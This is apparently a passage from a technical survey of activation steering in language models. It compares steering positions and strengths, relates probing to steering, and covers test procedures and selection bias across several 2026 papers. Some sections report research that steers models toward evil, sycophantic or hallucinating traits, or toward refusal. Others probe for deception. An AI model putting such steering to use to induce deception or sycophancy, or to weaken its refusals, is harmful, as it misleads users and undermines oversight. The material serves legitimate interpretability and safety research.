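Adding a vector at a prompt token changes that token's keys and values in all the layers above. These stay in memory, so every reply token can draw on them without further intervention. But each reply token receives only a fraction of the change. If a reply token gives 5% of its attention to the steered token, and that token's value has moved by 10 units, the attention output moves by about 0.5 units.

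At generated tokens, the software adds the vector at every step, directly to the hidden state that predicts the next token. It also caches these tokens' keys and values, so the hidden state at the hundredth generated token reflects both the vector added there and the effects of adding it at the previous 99.

The request about the lights has 20 tokens. With a reply of 32 tokens, the options are:

| Tokens changed | Number | How the vector affects the reply |
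|---|---|---|
| First prompt tokens | 2, for example | through attention, including attention from the rest of the prompt |
| All prompt tokens | 20 | through attention to a changed version of the whole request, and directly at the first word |
| Last prompt token | 1 | directly at the first word, then through attention and the words already written |
| All generated tokens | 32 | directly at every word after the first |
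| Every token | 52 | by all of these routes |
| A changing subset | 16, for example | directly at some words, through attention at the others |

The last prompt token determines the first word of the reply, so a vector added only from the first generated token onwards cannot change that word. This matters for refusal. Some implementations count the last prompt token as the first step of generation, so it helps to check the code before comparing results.

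The template tokens at the start of a chat prompt have the same hidden states for every request, so steering them makes the same change each time.

### Strengths at different positions

The same steering strength can be far too weak at one position and destructive at another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, studied why a vector works on one prompt and fails on another. They tested several application positions, each with its own range of strengths, and set the top of each range at the smallest strength that made most replies incoherent. The vectors were differences in means from the last prompt token, and the replies had at most 32 tokens.

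The table gives these maximum strengths for Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The totals are not from the paper. Each is the maximum strength multiplied by the number of steered tokens in the 20-token prompt and 32-token reply.

| Tokens changed | Maximum, Gemma | Maximum, Llama | Total, Gemma | Total, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
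| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 | 1,600 | 2,560 |
| Every token | 3 | 3 | 156 | 156 |

The total does not determine when the text breaks down, since the largest total is 32 times the smallest in both models. If a comparison used a strength of 5 for every choice of tokens, steering the whole prompt would ruin most replies. Steering only the last prompt token would use just a tenth of the maximum strength for Gemma and might seem to have no effect.

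The total is a poor guide partly because attention averages over tokens instead of summing them. If half of a reply token's attention goes to the prompt, and the value of every prompt token has moved by 5 units, the output moves by 2.5 units whether the prompt has 20 tokens or 200.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive a conversion rule from this. Adding a vector with strength $\lambda$ to a set of tokens $S$ has roughly the same effect on an attention output as adding it to a single token $j$ in the set with strength

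$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

The rule is exact if the vector leaves the attention weights unchanged. Suppose the last prompt token gets 4% of the attention and the whole prompt gets 50%. A strength of 5 on the whole prompt then corresponds to 5 × 0.5 / 0.04 = 62.5 on the last token, which is between the measured maxima of 50 and 80. These attention shares are invented, so the agreement shows only that the rule is plausible. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared a strength of 0.1 on 128 tokens with various strengths on one token. Of the single-token strengths they tried, the one predicted by the rule best reproduced the attention output from steering all 128 tokens.

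The rule doesn't explain why generated tokens can be steered so much more strongly than prompt tokens, even though they receive the vector directly. A likely reason is that steering only the generated tokens leaves the request intact. If the vector is added to every prompt token, the model has no unaltered version of the request to attend to as it writes the reply.

The maximum strengths are rough, round numbers, and the paper lists only one per model and position, although it tested two layers and 100 concepts. The maximum for generated tokens would probably be lower in longer replies, because each damaged word becomes context for the next. The maxima also mark where text breaks down, and the best strength for steering may be well below them.

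### Steering four prompt tokens

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for a few prompt tokens. They used AxBench, a benchmark in which the model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. For each concept, they used 72 instructions with example replies that contain it, and trained the vector to make such replies more likely. They trained the strength together with the direction, so each choice of tokens got its own vector and strength. This avoids the problem of comparing positions at a single strength.

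AxBench rates how well a reply expresses the concept, follows the instruction, and reads fluently, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. In the comparison of positions, Bao and colleagues used ten concepts per model. Each cell gives the overall score and then the concept score:

| Tokens changed | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
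|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 1.09 | 1.13 / 1.30 |

Steering the whole prompt made the replies express the concept most strongly but had the lowest overall score of these options in all three models, so the replies must have followed the instruction less well or become less fluent. Steering only the first four tokens made the replies express the concept least. Steering two tokens at each end gave the best overall score in all three models.

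The two scores in a cell may come from different training runs, because Bao and colleagues picked the best result for each score separately. They steered the last prompt token only together with other prompt tokens.

They then tested the choice of two tokens at each end on all 500 concepts for the Gemma models and on 100 for Qwen. The next table shows results for their better training method, which contrasts replies that contain the concept with replies that don't. It also includes results on grade-school mathematics problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, averaged over 50 concepts. Without steering, the three models solved 79%, 93% and 97% of these problems.

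| Measure | Model | Instruction in the prompt | Vector on every token | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench overall score | Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 | 0.769 | 0.803 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 1.060 | 0.982 | 1.102 |
| Mathematics problems solved | Gemma 2 2B | 61.0% | 5.6% | 50.3% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 88.6% | 4.2% | 66.8% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 6.9% | 79.2% |
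| Overall score on the mathematics prompts | Gemma 2 2B | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

On AxBench, steering four tokens was only slightly better than steering all of them, but in mathematics the difference was very large. When the vector was added to every token, the models solved almost no problems, probably because it pushed each step of the working towards an unrelated topic. Some loss of accuracy seems unavoidable, since even a plain instruction to mention the concept reduced it. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the models answered 54% to 74% correctly without steering, 51% to 59% with four tokens steered, and 38% to 41% with all tokens steered.

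The last three rows show a weakness of steering only a few prompt tokens. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, attention is divided between the four steered tokens and many others, and in both Gemma models steering those four scored lower overall than steering every token. Qwen was an exception, which Bao and colleagues attribute to its better use of the concept and the poor text that steering every token produced.

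Adding full-strength vectors to every token also worked best when the user's prompt told the model to avoid the concept, and instructing the model to include the concept worked worst. Lowering the vectors' strength to 80% or 50% did not resolve the conflict between resisting such prompts and keeping the model's other abilities.

Bao and colleagues argue that a vector made to be added to every token can't simply be added to a few prompt tokens instead, because the best directions differ and the strength must be chosen again. But Zhu and Zhu got good results by adding ordinary difference-in-means directions to one or a few tokens. They steered broader behaviours, such as refusal and politeness, and chose a new strength for each number of tokens.

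### One steered token in place of an added prompt

Zhu and Zhu asked when changing one token can do the same as adding a token to the prompt. Suppose the last input token has an attention weight $a_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the added token has $a_p$ and $v_p$. Together they contribute $a_t v_t + a_p v_p$ to the numerator of the attention formula and $a_t + a_p$ to the denominator. A single token does the same if its weight and value are

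$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

For example, if the input token has weight 2 and value 3, and the added token has weight 1 and value 9, the steered token must have weight 3 and value (6 + 9) / 3 = 5.

One vector has to produce both changes. It can do so if some direction in the hidden state affects the attention weight for this query but not the value. One part of the vector then sets the value, and another part, along that direction, corrects the weight. Such directions are usually easy to find. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and a head's value has only 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged.

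The match becomes weaker for several reasons:

- The attention weights depend on the query, which changes with every reply token. If the next query gives the two tokens weights of 2 and 4, the combined value should be (6 + 36) / 6 = 7, but the steered token's value is still 5. The match survives only those changes in the query that leave certain key differences unaffected. Outside this set, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it.
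- A longer prompt adds more tokens whose relative weights can change, which usually narrows the set of queries that preserve the match. Steering more tokens has the same effect.
- The vector has to work for all attention heads in the layer at once, and a vector that does this may not exist.
- The proof covers one layer and treats the other hidden states as fixed. In a real model, a change in one layer also alters the queries, keys and values in later layers.

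Zhu and Zhu checked part of this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B. After they fitted a vector to one query, the error was very small, but it grew as they moved the query away from the matching set. Errors also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

### Prefix steering

The partial match suggested that a brief intervention might be enough to steer a whole reply. In prefix steering, Zhu and Zhu add the vector only to the last prompt token and sometimes to the next few generated tokens. They used ordinary differences in means from the last prompt token, because a vector that matches a prompt exactly would have to be computed for each input. In OLMo 3 7B, the two kinds of vector had positive cosine similarities at the layers tested, which they describe in the appendix as partial alignment. The theory is therefore a reason to try prefix steering but doesn't prove that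 it will work.

They tested Qwen3 at 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion. They tried to steer the models to refuse harmful requests, write positively, write politely, and give the final answer to a math problem in one of two formats. For each case, they chose the layer and strength on 50 examples, accepting only settings that kept at least 80% of the model's score on a general test.

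Steering one or five tokens often gave much of the control that steering the full reply did, with less harm to the model's other abilities. Five tokens generally gave stronger control than one but reduced accuracy somewhat more. Steering the full reply gave the strongest control in some cases. An instruction in the prompt worked well for positive and polite writing and for putting the final answer in a box, which the models probably tend to do anyway. Steering worked better than an instruction for producing refusals and answers without a box.

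The formatting tasks are the most informative, because the steered behaviour appears only at the end, after the model has worked through the problem. Steering at the start still affected the format of the final answer. The steered token's keys and values may have carried the effect that far, or the model may have written something early on that led to the right format. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

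Their comparison may somewhat favour short prefixes. They tried only four strengths for the ordinary additive method, each ten times the last. If the best strength for steering the full reply lies between two of these, they had to use one that was too weak or one that damaged the text. A finer search could narrow the gap. They also compared prefixes with vectors whose strength declines gradually or adapts to the text. These vectors gave more control in several cases but did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

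### How unevenly a prompt changes the reply

An instruction in the prompt affects the hidden states at some reply tokens more than at others. To measure this, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write a reply under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then ran the model on the same reply with the instruction removed from the prompt. The difference between the two hidden states at a token is the instruction's effect on that token. In layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, this difference was large at some tokens and very small at others. Other models and instructions gave similar results.

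They then trained a steering method to imitate this pattern. It adds a single direction $z$ to each hidden state $h$, but calculates the strength from the hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

If $w \cdot h + b$ is −2 at one token, 0.3 at the next and 4 at a third, the method does not change the hidden state at the first token, changes it slightly at the second and changes it strongly at the third. One version is trained to reproduce the hidden states that the instruction causes. Another is trained to make the reply written under the instruction more likely.

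The table compares this method with a constant strength when both steer a single layer and train on the hidden states. Each score is an average over three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare the methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted $\alpha$ until coherence reached a set level, which is 80 out of 100 in the first two number columns and the average coherence of replies to a prompt with the instruction in the others.

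| Model | Constant, coherence 80 | Varying, coherence 80 | Constant, prompt's coherence | Varying, prompt's coherence | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.3 | 91.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 98.8 | 50.1 | 74.7 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.3 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength was better in all six comparisons, but the instruction was still more effective at the same coherence. When the researchers steered all layers, constant strengths did about as well as varying ones, with both scoring 96 to 99 at a coherence of 80. Later layers may adjust constant steering so that it ends up mostly where it's needed. The hidden states provide some evidence for this. At the steered layer, single-layer methods left them further from the prompted model's hidden states than they were without steering, but they came closer to the prompted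 model's in later layers.

The researchers also compared steering only the reply with steering both the question and the reply, and found no substantial difference. They adjusted the strength until coherence was equal, so this result doesn't conflict with the large differences in maximum strength that Gao, Zhang and colleagues found.

The gap between constant and varying strengths looked much larger on a test of following format instructions. With training on likely replies and steering at one layer, constant strengths reached 11% to 19% in four models, and varying strengths reached 55% to 66%. An instruction in the prompt reached 62% to 86%. But $\alpha$ was fixed at 1 in this test instead of being tuned for each method, so the test may exaggerate the benefit of varying the strength.

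The choice of tokens mattered less on AxBench. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Heyman and Vandeputte got 0.903 with a constant strength and 0.900 with a varying one when they trained on hidden states. Bao and colleagues' four-token vectors scored 0.905 in the same model and layer. Three different choices of tokens therefore gave almost the same score with the better training method for each. In Gemma 2 2B, however, varying the strength raised the score from 0.504 to 0.618 with training on likely replies.

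### Steering random tokens

If many tokens need little or no steering, a method could skip some of them. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tried the simplest version, which steers each token independently with a fixed probability $p$. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards fear, sadness or less toxic text. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, most of which are inactive at any given token.

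In Llama, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect. Random steering also outperformed an instruction in the prompt in five of the six combinations of model and goal, though sometimes only at a high $p$. Steering more tokens made the text more repetitive and less fluent. The best strength tended to rise as $p$ fell, so anyone who steers fewer tokens should search for a new strength.

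The paper also tested steering a block of the first 32 or 64 tokens, which had a weaker effect than steering random tokens. At $p$ = 0.5, steering random tokens raised the probability of fear in Llama about twice as much as steering a block of 32. But the block method chose at random whether to steer the block, so at $p$ = 0.5 half of the texts received no steering. This alone could halve the average effect, so the comparison doesn't show that early tokens are a poor choice.

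Random steering may also depend on early tokens. At $p$ = 0.5, it has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of missing all of the first five tokens, compared with about 33% (0.8⁵) at $p$ = 0.2. Good results at $p$ = 0.5 are therefore consistent with Zhu and Zhu's finding that a few early tokens are often enough.

### Steering where the reply falls behind

Largely the same researchers then asked which tokens to steer when the number is limited. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compare several rules that all steer the same share of tokens with the same direction and strength. Their simpler rule steers tokens whose hidden states score low along the desired direction and leaves alone those that already fit the target.

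The second rule also takes the recent past into account. It calculates how far the token's standardised score $\hat s_t$ falls short of a target $s^*$, keeps a running average of these errors, and turns both into a probability of steering:

$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

The probability $p_t$ is clipped to the range [0, 1]. With $\beta$ = 0.5, $p_0$ = 0.1, $\kappa_p$ = 0.2, $\kappa_i$ = 0.4 and no earlier errors, one error of 1 gives a running average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. After three such errors in a row, the average is 0.875 and the probability is 0.65. The rule therefore intervenes more often during sustained drift from the target than after a single off-target word.

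The baselines included random selection and rules that steer where the model is uncertain about the next word. The researchers used the same two models and three goals as before. At the smallest shares of steered tokens, their two rules had two to three times the effect of random selection and the uncertainty rules. As the share grew, the methods' effects became more similar. The rule with memory had 89% to 92% of the full effect on fear and sadness while steering about half of the tokens.

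To measure damage, they steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions. The first two numeric columns give the percentage of cases in which a judge model chose the steered reply over the unsteered one. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and higher values usually mean less fluent text. The unsteered replies had a perplexity of 23.0.

| Rule | Share of tokens steered | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
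|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 100% | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Random | 20% | 51.0% | 53.2% | 25.6 |
| Random | 50% | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| Random | 80% | 43.5% | 48.5% | 39.9 |
| Low score now | 20% | 53.0% | 56.4% | 23.1 |
| Low score now | 50% | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| Low score now | 80% | 52.2% | 53.8% | 27.8 |
| Low score now and recently | 20% | 52.5% | 56.4% | 22.8 |
| Low score now and recently | 50% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |
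| Low score now and recently | 80% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 26.5 |

Choosing tokens by their score kept perplexity much lower than choosing them at random. Even at 80%, it stayed below 28, compared with about 40 for random selection. The memory added little, lowering perplexity slightly, while the simpler rule had equal or higher preference rates in every row. The memory's clearest benefit was a larger effect on behaviour when few tokens could be steered. Some preference rates, such as 51.0% with a reported uncertainty of 2.8 points, are too close to 50% to show an improvement over no steering.

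Both papers rescaled the hidden states after adding the vector, limited how far the states could move along the direction, and discouraged repetition during generation. They applied these corrections to every rule for choosing tokens, so the comparison between rules is fair. Without the corrections, the perplexities may differ, and steering all tokens might do more damage.

### Matching the tokens to the task

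When the opening words of a reply largely determine the behaviour, as with refusal, the last prompt token is the natural place to start. Steering there directly affects the first word, needs no training beyond computing a difference in means, and adds nothing to later tokens. If one token isn't enough, the next step is to steer about five.

A vector trained to be added to two tokens at each end of the prompt is the best-supported choice for bringing a topic into replies to short prompts. It works slightly better than steering every token if only the topic matters, and far better if the model also has to calculate or reason. Steering only the first prompt tokens is a poor choice. On prompts of 1,000 tokens or more, the vector may lose much of its effect in a small model, and a plain instruction was more reliable in all three models tested.

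The effect of steering on long replies is harder to judge. The formatting results show that an early change can affect the end of a solution, but a tone has to stay consistent throughout. As the reply grows, the steered prompt tokens share attention with more text, although the words already written may sustain the tone. If the tone fades, steering only the generated tokens with low scores is a reasonable way to renew it, since this did little damage to fluency. None of these papers compared that approach with steering the same number of tokens in a short prefix.

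Steering every token makes sense when the effect has to survive a user's attempts to suppress it and some damage is acceptable. Steering every token or the whole prompt is also useful for a first check of whether a direction has any effect. In Bao and colleagues' comparison, steering the whole prompt expressed concepts most strongly. For mathematics, code or other work in which one wrong step spoils the result, steering fewer tokens is safer.

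Researchers need to search for a suitable strength again whenever they change the tokens to which they add the vector. For example, a difference-in-means vector that becomes destructive at a strength of 5 when added to the whole prompt may still be useful at 50 or more when added only to the last prompt token.

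## Testing a position before relying on it

A probe can read a property accurately at a token where changing the hidden state does not affect the reply. Sometimes the position is the problem, because many tokens hold copies of the same information and the model may use only some of them. In other cases the problem is the direction, because a probe can use anything that correlates with the property. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that reads a concept best is not the one that steers it best. *Representation Without Control* (2026) gives an example from a Gemma model that made risky choices. A direction for whether earlier outcomes counted as realised could be read in layer 18 and generalised to new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the choices.

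### Does the best detector steer best?

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes on Llama 3.1 8B for each of three behaviours: deception, treating a situation as high-stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). Four of the probes covered each combination of method (difference in means or logistic regression) and token choice (the last token or the mean over tokens). The fifth used logistic regression with attention pooling. They tested all five as detectors and three as steering vectors.

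To measure steering, they gave the model a transcript without the behaviour, added the vector to the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. Let $D$ be the probability of "YES" minus that of "NO", averaged over transcripts. The effect is

$$E = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}}}$$

where the other two averages come from unsteered transcripts with and without the behaviour. If $D$ is 0.2 with the behaviour and −0.6 without it, and steering raises the second number to −0.2, the effect is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

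The table gives the AUROC on data that differed from the training data, and then the steering effect at a strength of 2. The researchers scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 equals the gap between the two class averages.

| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, last token | 0.669 / not steered | 0.687 / not steered | 0.879 / not steered |
| Difference in means, mean | 0.654 / 0.35 | 0.737 / 1.34 | 0.802 / 0.40 |
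| Logistic regression, last token | 0.554 / not steered | 0.686 / not steered | 0.847 / not steered |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.706 / 0.04 | 0.774 / 0.32 | 0.825 / about 0 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.657 / 0.21 | 0.755 / 0.68 | 0.861 / 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, the best detector was the worst of the three steering vectors. For sycophancy, the attention probe was both the best detector and the best steering vector of the three. The difference in means from the last token detected sycophancy even better, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it, so whether the best sycophancy detector also steers best remains open. They argue that a direction measured at one token doesn't suit steering at every token. That reason is weak, because Arditi and colleagues measured their refusal direction at one token and steered with it at every token.

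Sycophancy was probably different because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word, so averaging diluted the difference. In one example, the attention probe gave 38% of its weight to that word. The researchers also chose the layers using the mean-pooled difference in means, which slightly favoured that method. For high stakes and sycophancy, the layers that steered best (6 to 10) came well before the layers that detected best (20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy).

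The steering effect measures how the model judges a transcript. When the model wrote its own replies, a judge model's scores often changed little. On the high-stakes test data, the difference-in-means vector had an effect of 1.34, but the urgency of the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a 1-to-10 scale, and their coherence fell from 6.21 to 3.92. On sycophancy, the same kind of vector at a strength of 1 had an effect of −0.92, meaning the model judged the transcripts to be less sycophantic, but the sycophancy of its own replies rose from 1.04 to 9.42 and their coherence fell from 8.17 to 4.17.

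Part of this disagreement may arise because Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript in one test but every token of the prompt and reply in the other. The judged scores are also rough, because each is an average over 24 replies and nobody compared the judge model with human raters.

Better directions can narrow the gap between reading and steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions that most affect later layers. This improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

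### The token before the question mark

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) studies models that write multiple-choice questions. These models favour certain letters for the correct answer. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, made it the first option 47% of the time. The researchers found that hidden states in the question text predict where the correct answer will go, before the model has written any options. In most models, the final token of the question was among the best positions for this prediction.

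They then took 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B had made A the correct answer and tried to move it to B. They computed vectors at the last two tokens of the question and added each at the token it came from. At the second-to-last token, a difference in means worked best in layers 11 to 15 and moved 22.2% of the answers to B in layer 13. At the final token, the best results were about 16% to 17%, and they varied more between layers.

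Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the final token is usually a question mark, whose hidden states may vary little in meaning, so a direction computed there would be less informative. This explanation doesn't fit easily with their finding that the final token was good for prediction. But their probe for that test was a small nonlinear network, which can use information that no single direction captures.

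Their design also changes the reading and application positions together. Adding the penultimate token's vector at the final token, and the final token's vector at the penultimate token, would show whether the direction or the place of intervention matters more.

Random vectors of the same length moved 8% to 10% of the answers to B at high strengths, so a good part of the 22.2% is not specific to the direction. The 22.2% is also the best result from many layers and strengths, and with 200 questions its standard error is about 3 points. The penultimate token's effect is more stable across neighbouring layers, which is better evidence for using that token than the difference between the two best scores.

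The share of answers that move to B also does not distinguish between very different outcomes. In one case, the model swapped two options and the question remained correct. In another, it kept the question and all four options but marked a wrong one as correct. In a third, it asked for the world's largest island but listed four oceans as the options.

### Readable at many tokens, steerable at a few

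In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) compared seven positions. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by instructions to rate how likely the answer was to be correct, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in "Confidence:", so the next token began the rating.

In one experiment, researchers computed a vector at each position and layer by subtracting the average hidden state for 25 answers with the lowest rating from the average for 25 with the highest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vectors could not have come from a difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers scaled each vector to 3% of the usual length of the hidden states, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added or subtracted it on 200 other questions.

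| Position | Could a probe read confidence? | Did steering change the rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | weakly | no |
| First answer token | not reported | no |
| Last answer token | not reported | yes |
| Newline after the answer | yes | yes, most in layers 21 to 25 |
| Token after that newline | yes | no |
| Colon within the instructions | yes | no |
| Final colon | yes | yes, most in layers 30 to 35 |

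The newline comes before the instructions, so its hidden state cannot depend on the request for a rating. The model had evidently computed something about its confidence before reading that request. The researchers left the last answer token out of their later tests because steering there might change the answer's content as well as the model's confidence in it.

A steering test can fail at a good position if the vector is poor. Kumaran and colleagues therefore also replaced the whole hidden state at the newline with the one from another question, which requires no vector. A hidden state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse replacement raised the rating of a low-confidence one. To control for general disruption, they also used hidden states from questions with the same confidence. Replacing the hidden state one token later had no such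 effect, even though information about confidence can be read from that token.

The result at the newline wasn't due to the size of the change, because steering changed the neighbouring token's hidden state by almost the same amount without affecting the rating. This was true even at a strength of 5, where the change was unusual. The paper describes the steered states as well within the natural range, which is true at a strength of 2 but not quite at 5. At 5, their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.992 to 0.995, whereas 95% of natural pairs lie above about 0.997.

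The role of a position can depend on the prompt. When the researchers stopped the final colon from attending to the newline, the rating hardly changed under the full instructions but changed in about 21% of cases under much shorter ones. The full instructions put more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon, so the information could probably reach the colon by other routes. The researchers did not test small changes in wording.

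### A test procedure

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for harmful requests in Llama 3 8B.

1. **State the property and a rival.** The property is that the request is harmful, and the main rival is that the model is about to refuse. Choose a test in which the two predict different results, such as the inverted question about harm. For directions from multiple-choice items, reassigning the answer letters does the same job. It also helps to reverse the property with as few changes to the text as possible. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) required its probe to give the opposite answer when the evidence in a nearly identical text pointed the other way.

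2. **List a few positions, with a reason for each.** Here, the last instruction token has the whole request to draw on, −5 is the first template token after it, −1 produces the first word of the reply, and an average over the request suits evidence that is spread out.

3. **Search positions and layers together on validation data.** In the confidence study, a search restricted to the best layer for the final colon could have missed the newline, which worked about ten layers earlier. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) searched both together and chose the end-of-turn token for Gemma 3 27B but the last prompt token for a Qwen model. For steering, the final choice should depend on steering results. To save computation, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) first ranked layers by how well they separated the classes. With mean-pooled vectors, steering at the top three layers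 recovered a median of 100% of the best layer's improvement, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. The ranking was least reliable for last-token vectors.

4. **Freeze the choice.** Write down the position, layer, direction, strength and any cut-off before looking at the test data. If a poor test result leads to another search, the old test set has become validation data and the next choice needs a new one. With few examples, nested cross-validation is an alternative. As *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains, an inner loop makes all the choices, and an outer loop tests the result on data that the inner loop didn't use.

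5. **Test on new data, other wording and another template.** Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the training format but 0.706 on role-play, where the lie was in the answer itself. When the template changes, match positions by role, as Raj does.

6. **Compare with controls.** Add several random vectors of the same length. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a vector from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the output Chinese, and random vectors reached only 2.7%. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search, including the choice of position and layer, to see what score chance alone can produce. If a probe reads single words, also give each word a fixed random label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well just by memorising words. Finally, repeat the intervention at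 a neighbouring token.

7. **Measure text quality along with the behaviour.** In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), one steering setting seemed to double the target behaviour, but 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) included quality in the search itself, choosing layers by the harmonic mean of three scores on 100 development prompts.

### Choosing the best of 160 candidates

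The search in step 3 makes the winner look better than it is. With five positions and 32 layers, there are 160 candidates. Suppose each probe has a true accuracy of 80% and the researcher scores it on 64 validation items. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{64}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 160 lies on average about 2.67 standard errors above the true value. The winner then appears to have an accuracy of 80 + 2.67 × 5 ≈ 93%, which is 13 points too high. (An exact calculation gives about 12 points, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.) On new items, it would score 80% on average, like every other candidate.

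Real candidates are not independent. They face the same 64 items, and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best layers of each tested model differed by less than 0.015 on the paper's correlation measure. If every pair of candidates has errors with a correlation of $\rho$, part of the error is common to all and cannot help one candidate beat another. The expected excess becomes

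$$2.67 \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times 5 \text{ points}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.75, it falls from 13.3 to 6.7 points. The figure of 13 points is therefore an upper estimate for this example.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much the best score among eight ways of prompting and sampling from Qwen2.5 7B overstated true performance. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the excess was 1.1 to 3.1 points, depending on the benchmark. Eight independent and equally good candidates with a standard error of 5 points would give an excess of about 7 points. When each candidate instead answered its own eight questions, the excess rose to between 7 and 19 points. It is therefore better to score all positions on the same items.

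Selection bias can also change a conclusion about layers. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed models of brain recordings and compared choosing the layer on test data with choosing it on validation data. Choosing on test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output layer only because the layer was chosen on test data.

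The bias can be small. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) checked its correctness probes with nested cross-validation and found differences of only +0.005 and −0.026 in AUROC. But the inner loop chose among ten settings for the number of dimensions, a much smaller search than one over 160 positions and layers.

A separate test set removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. The 95% interval extends about 10 points on either side with another 64 items, and about 4 points with 400.

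### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High validation scores, low test scores | The search picked a lucky candidate, or the test texts differ in kind | Score the frozen probe on new items from the validation source. A low score there points to luck, a high one to a difference between texts. |
| The probe's score follows length or punctuation | The classes differ in length, or the reading position holds different tokens in each class | Try to predict the label from length and the last token alone, then match the classes on both. |
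| The vector changes the answer letter but not free text | The vector contains a preference for a letter, or choosing a described behaviour differs from showing it | Reassign the letters. If the effect follows the old letter, balance the letters and extract the vector again. |
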